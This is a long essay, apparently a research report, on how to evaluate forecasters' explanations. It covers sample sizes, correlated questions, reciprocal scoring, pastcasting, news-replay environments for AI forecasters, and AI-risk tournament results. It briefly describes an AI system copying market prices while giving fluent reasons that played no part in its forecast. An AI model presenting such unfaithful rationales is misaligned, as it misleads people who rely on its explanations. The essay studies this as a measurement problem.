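A model can copy a forecast of 36% and still give fluent reasons for thinking the event unlikely. This is a mirroring explanation, because the model has looked up exactly what the audience expects, and the reasons may have played no part in the forecast. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. In its rationale for one decision, the system disclosed that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison.

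The organiser needs to subtract the latest crowd forecast the model could have found, or the crowd-relative score will give credit for copying. Dominus found that market prices on the day forecasts were due had an average Brier score of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for the prices forecasters saw, which were ten days older. A model that copied the current prices would therefore beat the older ones by an average of 0.0076 without any insight.

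Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models the market data openly and measuring how much they improve on it. Hiding the market price is less reliable, because a model with web access can find it elsewhere. To test explanations, an organiser could run the same model with and without the price. If the forecast moves from 60% to 36% while the reasons stay the same, the reasons did not produce the forecast.

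Models that rate explanations can also favour those that agree with the crowd. This tendency is easier to measure in models than in people, because an organiser can ask one copy of a model for a forecast based on the question alone and have a fresh copy rate the explanation, so that asking for the forecast can't influence the rating.

### How accurate AI forecasters are now

Tournaments on open questions avoid most of these leaks because the answers don't exist yet. In these tournaments, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, which is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring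 2026.

Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The choice of bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind the professionals. A tie does not prove equal skill either, because Metaculus's margin of error for the spring comparison ran from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots.

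Other tests have had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) warns that such placings are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests, although its author works with an AI forecasting company and considers the systems close to human performance.

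The high accuracy of these systems makes their explanations worth testing, but it is weak evidence that the explanations are right, because a bot can match professional forecasters by reasoning well, copying market prices, or both. Conditional questions would help to distinguish these cases, because they show whether a forecast changes when one of the stated reasons does, and fewer of them have a market price to copy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the kinds on which nobody yet knows how well AI forecasters perform.

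## How many questions a fair test needs

The tie between Metaculus's professional forecasters and its best bots could mean that they are equally skilled or that there were too few questions to show a difference. Tests of explanations have the same problem, because a single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was.

Suppose a forecaster gives a ceasefire a 10% chance of collapsing, and it collapses. Her forecast may still have been sound, because events with a 10% probability happen about one time in ten. If she makes ten such forecasts about unrelated events, and 10% is the right probability for each, the chance that at least one of the events happens is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. A critic looking for a forecast that seems wrong will probably find one, even though all ten were sound.

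### Telling 70% from 60%

Suppose that every event in a test has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster always states 70%, and her rival always states 60%. When an event happens, her Brier score is better than his by $0.16 - 0.09 = 0.07$. When it doesn't, hers is worse by $0.49 - 0.36 = 0.13$. Her average advantage is

$$0.7 \times 0.07 - 0.3 \times 0.13 = 0.01$$

On any one question the advantage is either 0.07 or −0.13, so its standard deviation is $0.20 \times \sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}$, or about 0.092. That is nine times the average. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level (two-sided), the organiser needs

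$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.092}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 660$$

independent questions. The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance of passing it, which statisticians call power.

With 100 questions, the power is only about 19%. The rival would get the better score about 12% of the time, since he wins whenever 64 or fewer of the 100 events happen. The number of questions needed rises quickly as the forecasts get closer. If the rival states 65% instead of 60%, the organiser needs about 2,640 questions.

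Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, warns that counting correct predictions is an extremely inefficient way to compare forecasters. In this example, counting could not distinguish the two forecasters, because both favour the same side on every question.

Real questions have many different probabilities. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulated questions with true probabilities drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, and compared a perfect forecaster with others who made random errors. Over 50 questions, the least accurate forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time. A forecaster with half as much random error, whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, did so about 24% of the time. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant in less than half of the simulated tests.

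### The best of three hundred

Luck matters more when an organiser picks a winner from a large field than when comparing two forecasters. Aldous simulated tests of 100 questions. When two forecasters had typical errors of 10 and 15 percentage points, the more accurate one won 78% of the time. He then simulated a contest among 300 forecasters, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate forecasters never won.

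This happens because the best forecasters all state nearly the same probabilities and get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants' scores vary more, and a few of them do better by luck. If every event has a 50% chance, a perfect forecaster's Brier scores on 100 questions add up to exactly 25. Someone who states 40% or 60% at random can expect a total of 26, but he has about a 15% chance of beating her. Among a couple of hundred people like him, some will almost certainly beat her.

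The paradox was weaker when even the best contestants made sizeable errors. In a field with typical errors from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters won more often, though still less reliably than one might guess. Aldous also points out that his contestants erred independently, while real people who read the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. Even so, the winner may just have been lucky, so an organiser who wants to learn what good reasoning looks like from the winner's explanations should first check whether the winner also does well on new questions.

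### Thousands of explanations, 24 questions

The Team Dynamics experiment collected ratings of 42,809 rationales, but on only 24 questions, an average of nearly 1,800 rationales per outcome. If a price unexpectedly jumps, everyone who argued for a rise gets lucky at once, so a thousand rationales on that question show little more than a hundred would.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If $N$ observations come in groups of $m$, they are worth about as much as

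$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between observations in the same group, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are duplicates. The table applies the formula to both sets of ratings, with assumed values of $\rho$.

| | Rationales | Questions | Effective number, ρ = 0.01 | Effective number, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 5,190 | 87 | 3,270 | 1,320 |
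| Team Dynamics | 42,809 | 24 | 2,270 | 475 |

Team Dynamics has eight times as many rationales as ACE but provides less evidence at either value of $\rho$. Collecting more rationales on the same 24 questions would hardly help, since the effective number can never exceed $24/\rho$ (2,400 or 480). The true figures may be a little lower because some of the 24 outcomes are closely related. Karvetski and colleagues note that four of the questions asked for forecasts at two dates supported by a single rationale.

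Even values of $\rho$ this small can matter. In a study of how ratings correlate with accuracy, $\rho$ is roughly the variance of that correlation across questions, so a $\rho$ of 0.01 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.10, and a $\rho$ of 0.05 to one of about 0.22. The average correlation in Team Dynamics was 0.19. With the larger standard deviation, the rationales that readers preferred would come with slightly worse forecasts on several questions, which seems quite possible.

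Team Dynamics measured accuracy by a forecaster's rank among everyone who answered the same question. Ranking removes differences in difficulty, because the average rank is the same on hard and easy questions. But it doesn't remove the luck of which outcome occurred. Suppose readers prefer the case for a rise in the oil price. Highly rated rationales will then tend to come with high ranks if the price rises and low ranks if it falls, so one event determines the result for all 1,800 rationales.

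Karvetski and colleagues compared people's ratings with the language model's markers using a standard test for two correlations measured on the same data. The test treats every rationale as an independent observation, and they mention no adjustment for shared questions, although they did keep each question's rationales together when they split the ACE data to fit the markers. In Team Dynamics, people's correlation of 0.19 was higher than the markers' 0.16, with a one-sided p-value below 0.001. The p-value would be about 0.12 with 2,270 independent observations and about 0.29 with 475, so it is unclear whether people or the markers did better there. The markers' lead in ACE, 0.23 to 0.07, would remain significant at either value of $\rho$.

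An organiser can avoid guessing $\rho$ by calculating the correlation separately for each question and treating the 24 results as her data. She can also use a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis thousands of times on random draws from the data to see how much the result varies. The bootstrap has to draw whole questions, each with all its rationales, because drawing single rationales would again treat rationales for the same question as independent.

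### What averaging can repair

A forecaster's record in one ACE season correlated at only 0.13 with the accuracy of their individual forecasts in the next season, but at 0.70 with their accuracy over that whole season.

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, explain the effect of averaging with a model from educational testing, $X = T + E$. The observed score $X$ is the person's true skill $T$ plus an error $E$. If the errors are random and average zero, they largely cancel over a long record, while skill stays the same. Suppose skill accounts for a share $h$ of the variation in single scores. A perfect measure of skill would then correlate with the average of $n$ scores at

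$$\sqrt{\frac{nh}{1 + (n-1)h}}$$

If $h$ is 2%, this is 0.14 for one forecast and 0.71 for the average of 50. These figures happen to be close to ACE's, but averaging probably doesn't explain all of the rise in ACE's figures. Diligence also raises the season score, and it may carry over from one season to the next.

Ratings show the same pattern. The correlation between ACE forecasters' average rating and their accuracy over the season was 0.26 among those with at least one rated rationale, 0.36 among those with at least five, and 0.40 among those with at least ten. People who write more may differ in other ways, but averaging more ratings would produce much of this increase.

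Averaging works only if the errors are random. Himmelstein and colleagues point out that forecasters must either answer the same questions or have their scores adjusted for difficulty. In their data, forecasts also became steadily more accurate as the resolution date approached. Someone who picks easy questions or waits until the last week will therefore seem skilled, however many questions she answers.

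A writer who mirrors the audience also benefits on question after question, so averaging makes his advantage clearer instead of removing it. Averaging also can't remove luck that all the forecasters share. In Karvetski and colleagues' study, 2,221 Team Dynamics forecasters had at least ten rated rationales, but they were all forecasting the same 24 outcomes.

When a reader has to choose between two explanations of the ceasefire, the correlation that applies is still the one for single forecasts, which was only 0.07 in ACE. If she knows the writers' track records, she should probably give those more weight than her own rating of the explanations.

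### Questions that share a cause

Questions can also depend on one another. Of the 1,499 machine-written questions from Bosse and colleagues, 121 were about diplomacy in the Gaza war. One was whether at least ten hostages would be released alive under a negotiated agreement, and another was whether at least 2,170 truckloads of aid would be collected from the crossings in December. A truce would make both outcomes more likely. If a forecaster's scores on each pair of these questions had a correlation of 0.1, the 121 questions would provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

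Bosse and colleagues had a language model compare random pairs of questions within each topic, and it judged 70% of the pairs to be about completely different entities or events. This comparison helps find near-duplicates, but it doesn't measure whether the outcomes are linked. Questions about hostages and aid trucks have different subjects, but their outcomes may depend on the same truce.

Repeated forecasts of the same quantity also produce linked outcomes. Dominus notes that ForecastBench takes up to eight forecasts on each question it generates from datasets. Some of these questions ask whether a share price will be higher on a later date than it is now. If the price collapses in the first week, the answers for all eight dates may well be "no".

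Elections can link questions that seem to have little in common. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering many questions about American politics and the economy in 2025. An honest forecaster estimates each answer under both possible presidents and averages the estimates. A gambler answers every question as if one candidate were certain to win. If that candidate wins, the gambler will look brilliant on dozens of questions because of one correct guess.

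They illustrate this with a hidden coin toss that decides whether every event in a test has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of happening. An honest forecaster says 50% for every event and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler says two-thirds for every event. He can expect a score of 0.222 if the chance is two-thirds and 0.333 if it is one-third, or 0.278 on average. He is the worse forecaster, but in a long test he beats the honest one about half the time. If a second gambler bets the other way, one of the two gamblers will nearly always win, and the honest forecaster will come second.

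### Gambling for first place

Prizes for first place make this kind of bet attractive. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who chose answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each forecast. The winner also considered how many competitors were likely to make similar predictions, since a good score is less likely to win if many others share it.

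A test of explanations may reward gambling even more. A writer who assumes the result of an election can explain its consequences without hedging. Readers in ACE barely penalised extreme confidence, so the writer's ratings would hardly suffer, and half the time the forecasts would look excellent.

Paying writers for their average score instead of their rank removes most of the incentive to gamble, though they may still want a top place for publicity. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters in several separate periods, because a gambler is unlikely to guess right every time. Both the forecasting dates and the resolution dates have to differ between periods. If someone makes all her forecasts in September 2024, the result of the November election will affect whether she is right about both spring and autumn 2025.

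### Keeping only the uncertain questions

Restricting a test to questions on which the crowd is unsure also changes how many questions it needs. The effect depends on how forecasters err. If one forecaster states the true chance $p$ and her rival is wrong by $d$, the calculation for 70% and 60% becomes

$$n \approx \frac{31.4\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

The table compares a rival who is always ten points too low with one whose odds are always a third too low.

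| True chance | Ten points too low | Questions needed | Odds a third too low | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 785 | 40% | 785 |
| 70% | 60% | 660 | 61% | 790 |
| 90% | 80% | 280 | 86% | 1,540 |

With a fixed gap of ten percentage points, questions near 50% need a larger sample because their outcomes are the noisiest. But a ten-point error is more serious at 90%, where it doubles the stated chance that the event won't happen, so the simulation from Metaculus added its errors to the logarithm of the odds. If real forecasters err in a similar way, questions near 50% are more informative, and the organiser needs about half as many at 50% as at 90%.

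In a mixed test, the most uncertain questions affect the Brier score most. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 events that each have a 50% chance and 50 that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the others averages about 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but improves her score on the 50% events from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10 and wins. An organiser who cares about foreseeing rare disasters should therefore report the scores on rare events separately.

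### Planning a study

An organiser who wants to know whether ratings predict accuracy can plan the study as follows.

1. Choose the smallest correlation worth finding, after subtracting audience expectation. With one explanation per question, 80% power requires about $7.85/r^2$ questions. That is about 1,600 for the 0.07 seen in ACE and about 220 for the 0.19 in Team Dynamics.

2. Run a pilot to see how much the correlation varies between questions. Subtract the variation that chance alone would produce, which is about $1/m$ with $m$ explanations per question. What remains is an estimate of $\rho$.

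3. Decide how many explanations to collect per question. If $\rho$ is 0.05, ten explanations of one question are worth about seven independent ones and 20 are worth about ten, but no number is worth more than 20. A study looking for a correlation of 0.07 could therefore use about 230 questions with ten explanations each, or about 160 with 20 each.

4. List the elections, wars and markets that several questions depend on. Treat each such set of questions as one group, and limit its size. If most of the questions fall into a few groups, add unrelated questions or a second test period.

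5. Allow for losses. If only a quarter of the candidate questions have an uncertain crowd forecast, and 5% of those end up void, 230 usable questions require nearly 1,000 candidates. Few projects can find that many in a year, so the organiser may have to settle for detecting only a larger correlation.

6. Before the first question resolves, write down the analysis, including the groups that the bootstrap will draw and the date on which the study will end. Someone who checks the results every week and stops as soon as they are significant will find too many false differences. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* offers a method for comparing two forecasters' average scores as the results come in, which suits a study that can't wait for its last question.

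## What can be done about the wait

The study planned above needs about 230 usable questions with ten explanations each, or about 1,600 with one each. Forecasting tournaments have been slow to resolve questions by that standard. According to FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* (2026), the Good Judgment Project, a research team in the ACE tournament, resolved about 500 questions in four years. At that pace, 1,600 would take about 13 years. The professional superforecasters at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, took eight years to accumulate 554. Metaculus has scored about 12,000 in a decade, many of them recently and through an automated process.

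FutureSearch builds forecasting systems and promotes a faster kind of test, so it has an interest in making the wait look long. But its first figure is close to the 498 questions that Murmann and Beisemann count in a four-year geopolitical tournament.

Asking more questions doesn't shorten the wait for an answer to one about 2050 or 2100. Researchers have proposed several ways to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. They designed these methods mostly to compare forecasters, so anyone who uses them to test explanations has to check whether readers' existing beliefs can influence the score again.

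### A tournament about the year 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute faced an extreme version of this problem in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. They answered 172 questions about nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other subjects, with deadlines from 2024 to 2100. Over four stages they made forecasts, wrote rationales and revised both in discussion with teammates.

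Forecasts about 2100 could not be rewarded for accuracy within a reasonable time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) explains that the organisers instead offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The participants wrote more than five million words, but few changed their minds. Avital Morris, in another account written with the institute, reports that on the most divisive questions, such as extinction caused by AI, people disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start.

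Some participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten the subject. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest another reason, which is that people may look for evidence that confirms what they already think when no outcome will soon show whether they are wrong. This would fit the forecasts of the participants most worried about AI, which were extreme on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

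Persuasion is a poor measure of an explanation's quality under these conditions. If almost no readers change their minds, strong and weak arguments both score about zero, and the few readers who are persuaded may have half agreed already.

It would also be hard to measure what readers expected beforehand and subtract it. In a survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in X") instead of percentages estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller among tournament participants, but nobody had tested that.

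Even waiting until 2100 would hardly settle the dispute. If humanity survives, the outcome will favour the superforecasters' 1% estimate over the experts' 6% by only $0.99/0.94$, or about 1.05 to 1.

### Questions that resolve sooner

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on them. The experts did better on AI. They gave an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes on four measures of progress, including a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the superforecasters gave 9.7%. The superforecasters came closer on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while their median forecast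 was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

The institute hoped that accuracy on these questions would indicate whose views about 2100 to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero. With 38 questions on a few shared subjects, the institute could easily have missed a modest correlation. The questions may also have tested the wrong part of the argument.

In her summary of the teams' rationales about AI, Rose Hadshar distinguishes several points of dispute, including whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, whether it would have the means and the incentive to cause a catastrophe, and whether people would give it control of important systems. A benchmark score from 2024 is evidence mainly about the first.

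A survey after the tournament suggests that the first point explains little of the disagreement. Among those who replied, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% and AI experts put it at 2%, a ninefold gap. When asked to assume that AI capable of replacing human labour would exist by 2070, the two groups gave 1% and 6%, still a sixfold gap. These ratios are rough because the two questions were worded slightly differently and only about 20 experts answered.

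Like the sub-questions about inflation and interest rates, early questions help only where the two sides predict different answers. Morris says that on many of the tournament's short-run questions, their predictions did not differ.

Short deadlines can also change which kind of reasoning scores well. FutureSearch gives an example from a Metaculus tournament, which asked what category of norovirus detection a nationwide wastewater survey would show on 1 August 2026. A recent chart and some knowledge of the virus's seasonal pattern would probably be enough to answer it. In continuing tests, long-range questions are missing from the results for years. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, and that most of these had short horizons.

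A short-horizon question is about an event that hasn't happened yet, so nobody knows the outcome. People still have expectations, though, and over a few months they are usually right to expect little change. On the tournament's resolved questions, individual forecasters did not beat either a formula that always predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. A writer can therefore do well by defending the status quo, so the organiser needs to compare the writer with both formulas as well as with the crowd forecast.

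### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Some faults in a set of forecasts are visible before anything happens. Suppose the writer who believes in the monitors gives the ceasefire an 85% chance of holding if they reach the border crossing and a 50% chance if they don't. She thinks there is a 20% chance that they will get there. Her overall forecast should then be

$$0.2 \times 0.85 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.57$$

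If she has written 75%, her explanation and her forecast do not fit together, and she can find that out in March.

FutureSearch says the best AI forecasters rarely fail arithmetic checks like this one, and it looks for subtler problems. Suppose a forecaster gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These numbers break no law of probability, but they imply that if Russia did invade another European country, there would be about a seven in eight chance that it invaded Austria.

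FutureSearch had a language model look for oddities of this kind in nine AI agents' forecasts and revise the forecasts. It measured each agent's inconsistency by how far the revisions moved its forecasts, in percentage points per question. The questions came from FutureSearch's own benchmark. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes the benchmark as 1,907 resolved questions that agents research in a frozen snapshot of the internet. All nine agents had answered 1,430 of the yes-or-no questions.

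The most consistent of the nine agents, built on Claude Opus 5, needed 0.96 points of revision per question and was also the most accurate. The least consistent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, needed 2.04 points and was the least accurate. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85 across all nine. Consistency separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for accuracy. The revisions improved every agent's Brier score, by 0.0003 to 0.0031, but only four of the improvements were statistically significant.

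This evidence is promising, but it comes from one company, and several of the nine agents share an underlying model, so the correlation rests on fewer than nine independent cases. The measure could apply to 30-year questions as easily as to 30-day ones, as FutureSearch argues, but the questions behind the 0.85 correlation all resolved within weeks or months.

A consistent set of beliefs can still be false. FutureSearch accepts this but thinks it would be rare, because every forecast would have to seem reasonable while all of them were wrong in ways that fit together. It is probably rarer among AI agents than among people with a grand theory.

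A writer who believes that a secret agreement governs the war can make forecasts about the monitors, the militia and the election that are perfectly consistent with each other but all wrong.

The review can still depend on what the reviewer expects. Arithmetic alone cannot show that an invasion of Austria is absurd, so the reviewing model has to draw on its own beliefs about the world. If it forecasts well, agents that share its beliefs will need few revisions and will also tend to be accurate, even if consistency contributes nothing. FutureSearch's results do not show whether agents that need few revisions are accurate because they are consistent or because they share the reviewer's beliefs. A writer who copies the crowd would also pass, provided the crowd is consistent.

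### Paying people to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The reasoning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, is that if forecasters all expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting people with strong forecasting records into two teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

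One experiment tested reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters against other people's forecasts instead of the outcomes. It asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for coming closest to the outcomes, and the reciprocal group for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group's prizes depended on a random draw. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the outcome group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the random-draw group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the outcome group (−0.51 compared with −0.61).

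Trying to match the superforecasters' forecasts was therefore almost as good as trying to predict the outcome itself. For oil prices four weeks ahead, those forecasts are probably close to the outcome, because everyone can look up the same data. But the method's main attraction is that it can be used on questions that will never have an answer. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters used it to estimate how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would change the number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States.

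The paper's own model shows how expectation affects the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives weight $\alpha$ to being right and weight $\pi$ to matching the others, where $\pi$ grows with the prize. If her honest estimate is $t$ and she expects the others to say $m$, her best report is

$$\frac{\alpha t + \pi m}{\alpha + \pi}$$

When she expects the others to agree with her, $m = t$ and she reports her honest estimate. But if her own estimate is 20%, she expects the others to say 80%, and she gives matching them three times the weight of being right, she should report 65%. A larger prize moves her report closer to 80%.

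Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose recruiting forecasters with such good records that nobody expects them to be biased. To deal with private information, they recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But one person's discovery will not move the team's median forecast unless that person convinces many of the others.

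The 100 questions used earlier show what the method costs a writer with real insight. Suppose the other team always gives the crowd's 80%. The mirroring writer matches it every time and gets a perfect reciprocal score. The analyst, who foresaw 14 of the 20 surprises, has an average squared distance from the team of

$$\frac{82(0.927-0.8)^2 + 18(0.222-0.8)^2}{100} \approx 0.073$$

Her crowd-relative score was also 0.073. The numbers match because a calibrated forecaster's expected advantage over the crowd equals her average squared distance from it. Reciprocal scoring therefore penalises her by exactly the advantage her extra knowledge gives her. Scoring her against a team of forecasters like her would be fairer, but an organiser needs a record of outcomes to identify them.

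The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rates participants on how well they predict others' forecasts, for questions about years after 2030. Participants who scored well tended to give lower risks. The median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts, but 0.24% among the five who scored best. Their better scores may not mean that the lower estimates are more reliable. Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

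Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose judging how insightful explanations are by how well forecasters predict one another's judgments. This could identify explanations that make a point of view clear, even if that point of view is false. Such reciprocal forecasts may be more useful for measuring what an audience expects. An organiser has to subtract this expectation anyway, and it is otherwise hard to find for questions about 2100.

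### Past events that participants don't know about

Another approach is to use events that have already happened and hide the outcomes from the participants. *Introducing Pastcasting* (2022) describes a website where people forecast resolved questions from Metaculus and Good Judgment Open as if it were an earlier date. Its search tool looks for pages from before that date and can fetch archived copies of them. The site scores each forecast against the crowd forecast at the time.

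Participants are blind to the outcome only if they have never heard it, and the site relies on them to press a button to skip questions they remember. Later knowledge can interfere even when they don't know the answer. One user reported that his starting beliefs were "wrong in strange ways" because he knew of something that had happened after the deadline. Paleka and colleagues point out that the fact that a past question can be graded may also give away its answer.

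Choosing obscure questions helps people stay blind to the outcome but biases the sample. Border disputes that turn into wars become famous, so the ones few people remember are mostly those that faded away. "Nothing happened" will therefore be the right answer to obscure questions unusually often, which favours writers who always expect it.

Archives contain answers that are not yet known, and these cover much longer periods. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) propose tournaments in which historians make "retrodictions", or predictions of what newly released documents will show. The organisers would collect the documents, describe their context, and record each historian's prediction, reasons and confidence.

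One of their examples is Britain's First World War debts to the United States. At least one historian had concluded that the friendship between Churchill and Roosevelt effectively settled the issue in 1940. Papers in archives on both sides of the Atlantic later showed that the debts caused diplomatic tension for decades. A tournament held before historians saw those papers could have taken only an afternoon to test an explanation of events spanning several decades.

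Organisers of such a tournament can introduce bias because, unlike the historians, they know what the files contain. They may choose the most surprising files, which would favour contrarians. Their descriptions of the context may also hint at the answers, as the background of a published abstract can. They could avoid the first risk by picking files at random from the catalogue, and the second by having someone who has not read the files write the descriptions.

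If historians made predictions about files that are still closed, no one involved would know the contents in advance. Britain's National Archives withholds many government documents for 20 years, and historians often know which files exist and when they will open. They could record their predictions a month before a release. They can also publish predictions before they visit an archive or interview a witness.

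Even when the documents are hidden, historians share expectations because they have read the same standard accounts, and they may prefer an explanation that agrees with those accounts. No market price exists for the contents of a closed file, so the organiser would have to ask a separate group of historians what they expect. Gill and colleagues report no tournament results. A pilot project, also called *Predicting the Past*, aims to find out how best to collect and assess retrodictions.

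### Replaying the news for language models

A replay environment lets a language model research a past event using only articles dated up to a chosen day. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from 1,568 resolved Polymarket events and 18.8 million news articles. The model forecasts each event on several successive dates, usually three to ten. On each date it can search and read the articles published so far and run calculations. The software keeps the outcome and the market price out of the model's instructions, then scores the forecast immediately.

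The articles are stored copies, and the search tool ranks them by how closely their text matches the query. This avoids two leaks that affect present-day search engines: later edits to pages and rankings that reflect later interest. A wrongly dated article could still reveal later events.

Ye and colleagues tested 12 models on 230 events from March to June 2026. Access to research tools improved the Brier scores of all 12. With the tools, the models' average score also improved as events unfolded, from 0.670 over the earliest third of an event's dates to 0.606 over the final third. Without them, it barely changed. The best model scored 0.546, worse than the market's 0.498. These scores are for questions with several possible answers, so they are not comparable with scores for yes-or-no questions.

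The market's lead may be larger than it looks, because the researchers removed events on which the market was already nearly certain of the outcome that occurred. Suppose the market gives 98% to one answer on each of 100 events and is right about 98 of them. The rule would remove the 98 events it got right and keep the two it got wrong. A writer who copied the market's forecasts would then look worse than he should, and one who went against them would look better.

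In one version of the test, the model keeps a notebook of its current assessment, the evidence for it and the open questions, and rereads it on the next date. The notebook cut research costs by a median of 24% but improved the Brier scores of only six of the 12 models. It would still be valuable for testing explanations, because an organiser could check whether the forecast changes when a fact in the notebook turns out to be false.

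*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues) describes a similar environment with 1,417 questions and 15 million documents. It keeps a full record of each agent's reasoning, which readers could start rating at once. But people who follow the news may know the outcomes, so the most reliable raters would be models that finished training before the events. Those models could still pick up expectations from the documents, which often quote betting odds and expert opinion.

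Replay is fast. FutureSearch says it can grade a full run of its benchmark in hours, at about a dollar per forecast. But the benchmark's current questions all come from May and June, so many probably depend on the same few wars, elections and markets.

### Models trained only on older text

Replay does not work for ten-year questions, because current models have already learned what happened over the past decade. A model trained only on older text would not have that problem.

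In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) took Qwen3, an open-weight model released in April 2025, and trained it further on about 50,000 questions written from news up to that month. They then tested it on events from May to August. The model could read only stored articles published at least a month before each question resolved. A version with 8 billion parameters became about as accurate as much larger commercial models.

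Some of the training questions contained clues to their answers. When the researchers left these clues in, training made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to rely on them. Training on questions that resolved soon also made the model's long-term predictions more consistent with one another, but nobody knows yet whether it made them more accurate.

For a ten-year test, the model's knowledge might have to stop in 2016. Its developers would then need to exclude all later material from its training, including new editions of older books, web pages updated since then, and recent examples used to teach it to answer questions. With less text to learn from, the model might also write less well than current ones.

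A model with a 2016 training cutoff would not know the events of the following decade, but its developers and human readers would, so other models with the same cutoff would have to rate the explanations. Text from 2016 records what people expected at the time, and the model could repeat those expectations without any leakage. The organiser could use polls and market prices from that year to measure those expectations and subtract them.

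The table compares the substitutes. "Blind" means not knowing the outcome.

| Substitute | Time saved | Who is blind | How expectation can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon questions | Years or decades, but weeks or months of waiting remain | Everyone | Readers expect little change and are usually right |
| Consistency checks | The whole wait | Everyone | The reviewer corrects forecasts towards its own beliefs |
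| Reciprocal scoring | The whole wait | Everyone | Other people's expectations are the target |
| Past questions for people | The whole wait | Participants who have not heard the answer, but not the organisers | Later knowledge shapes beliefs, and forgotten events favour "no change" |
| Newly released documents | Often decades | The historians, but not organisers who have read the files | Historians have read the same standard accounts |
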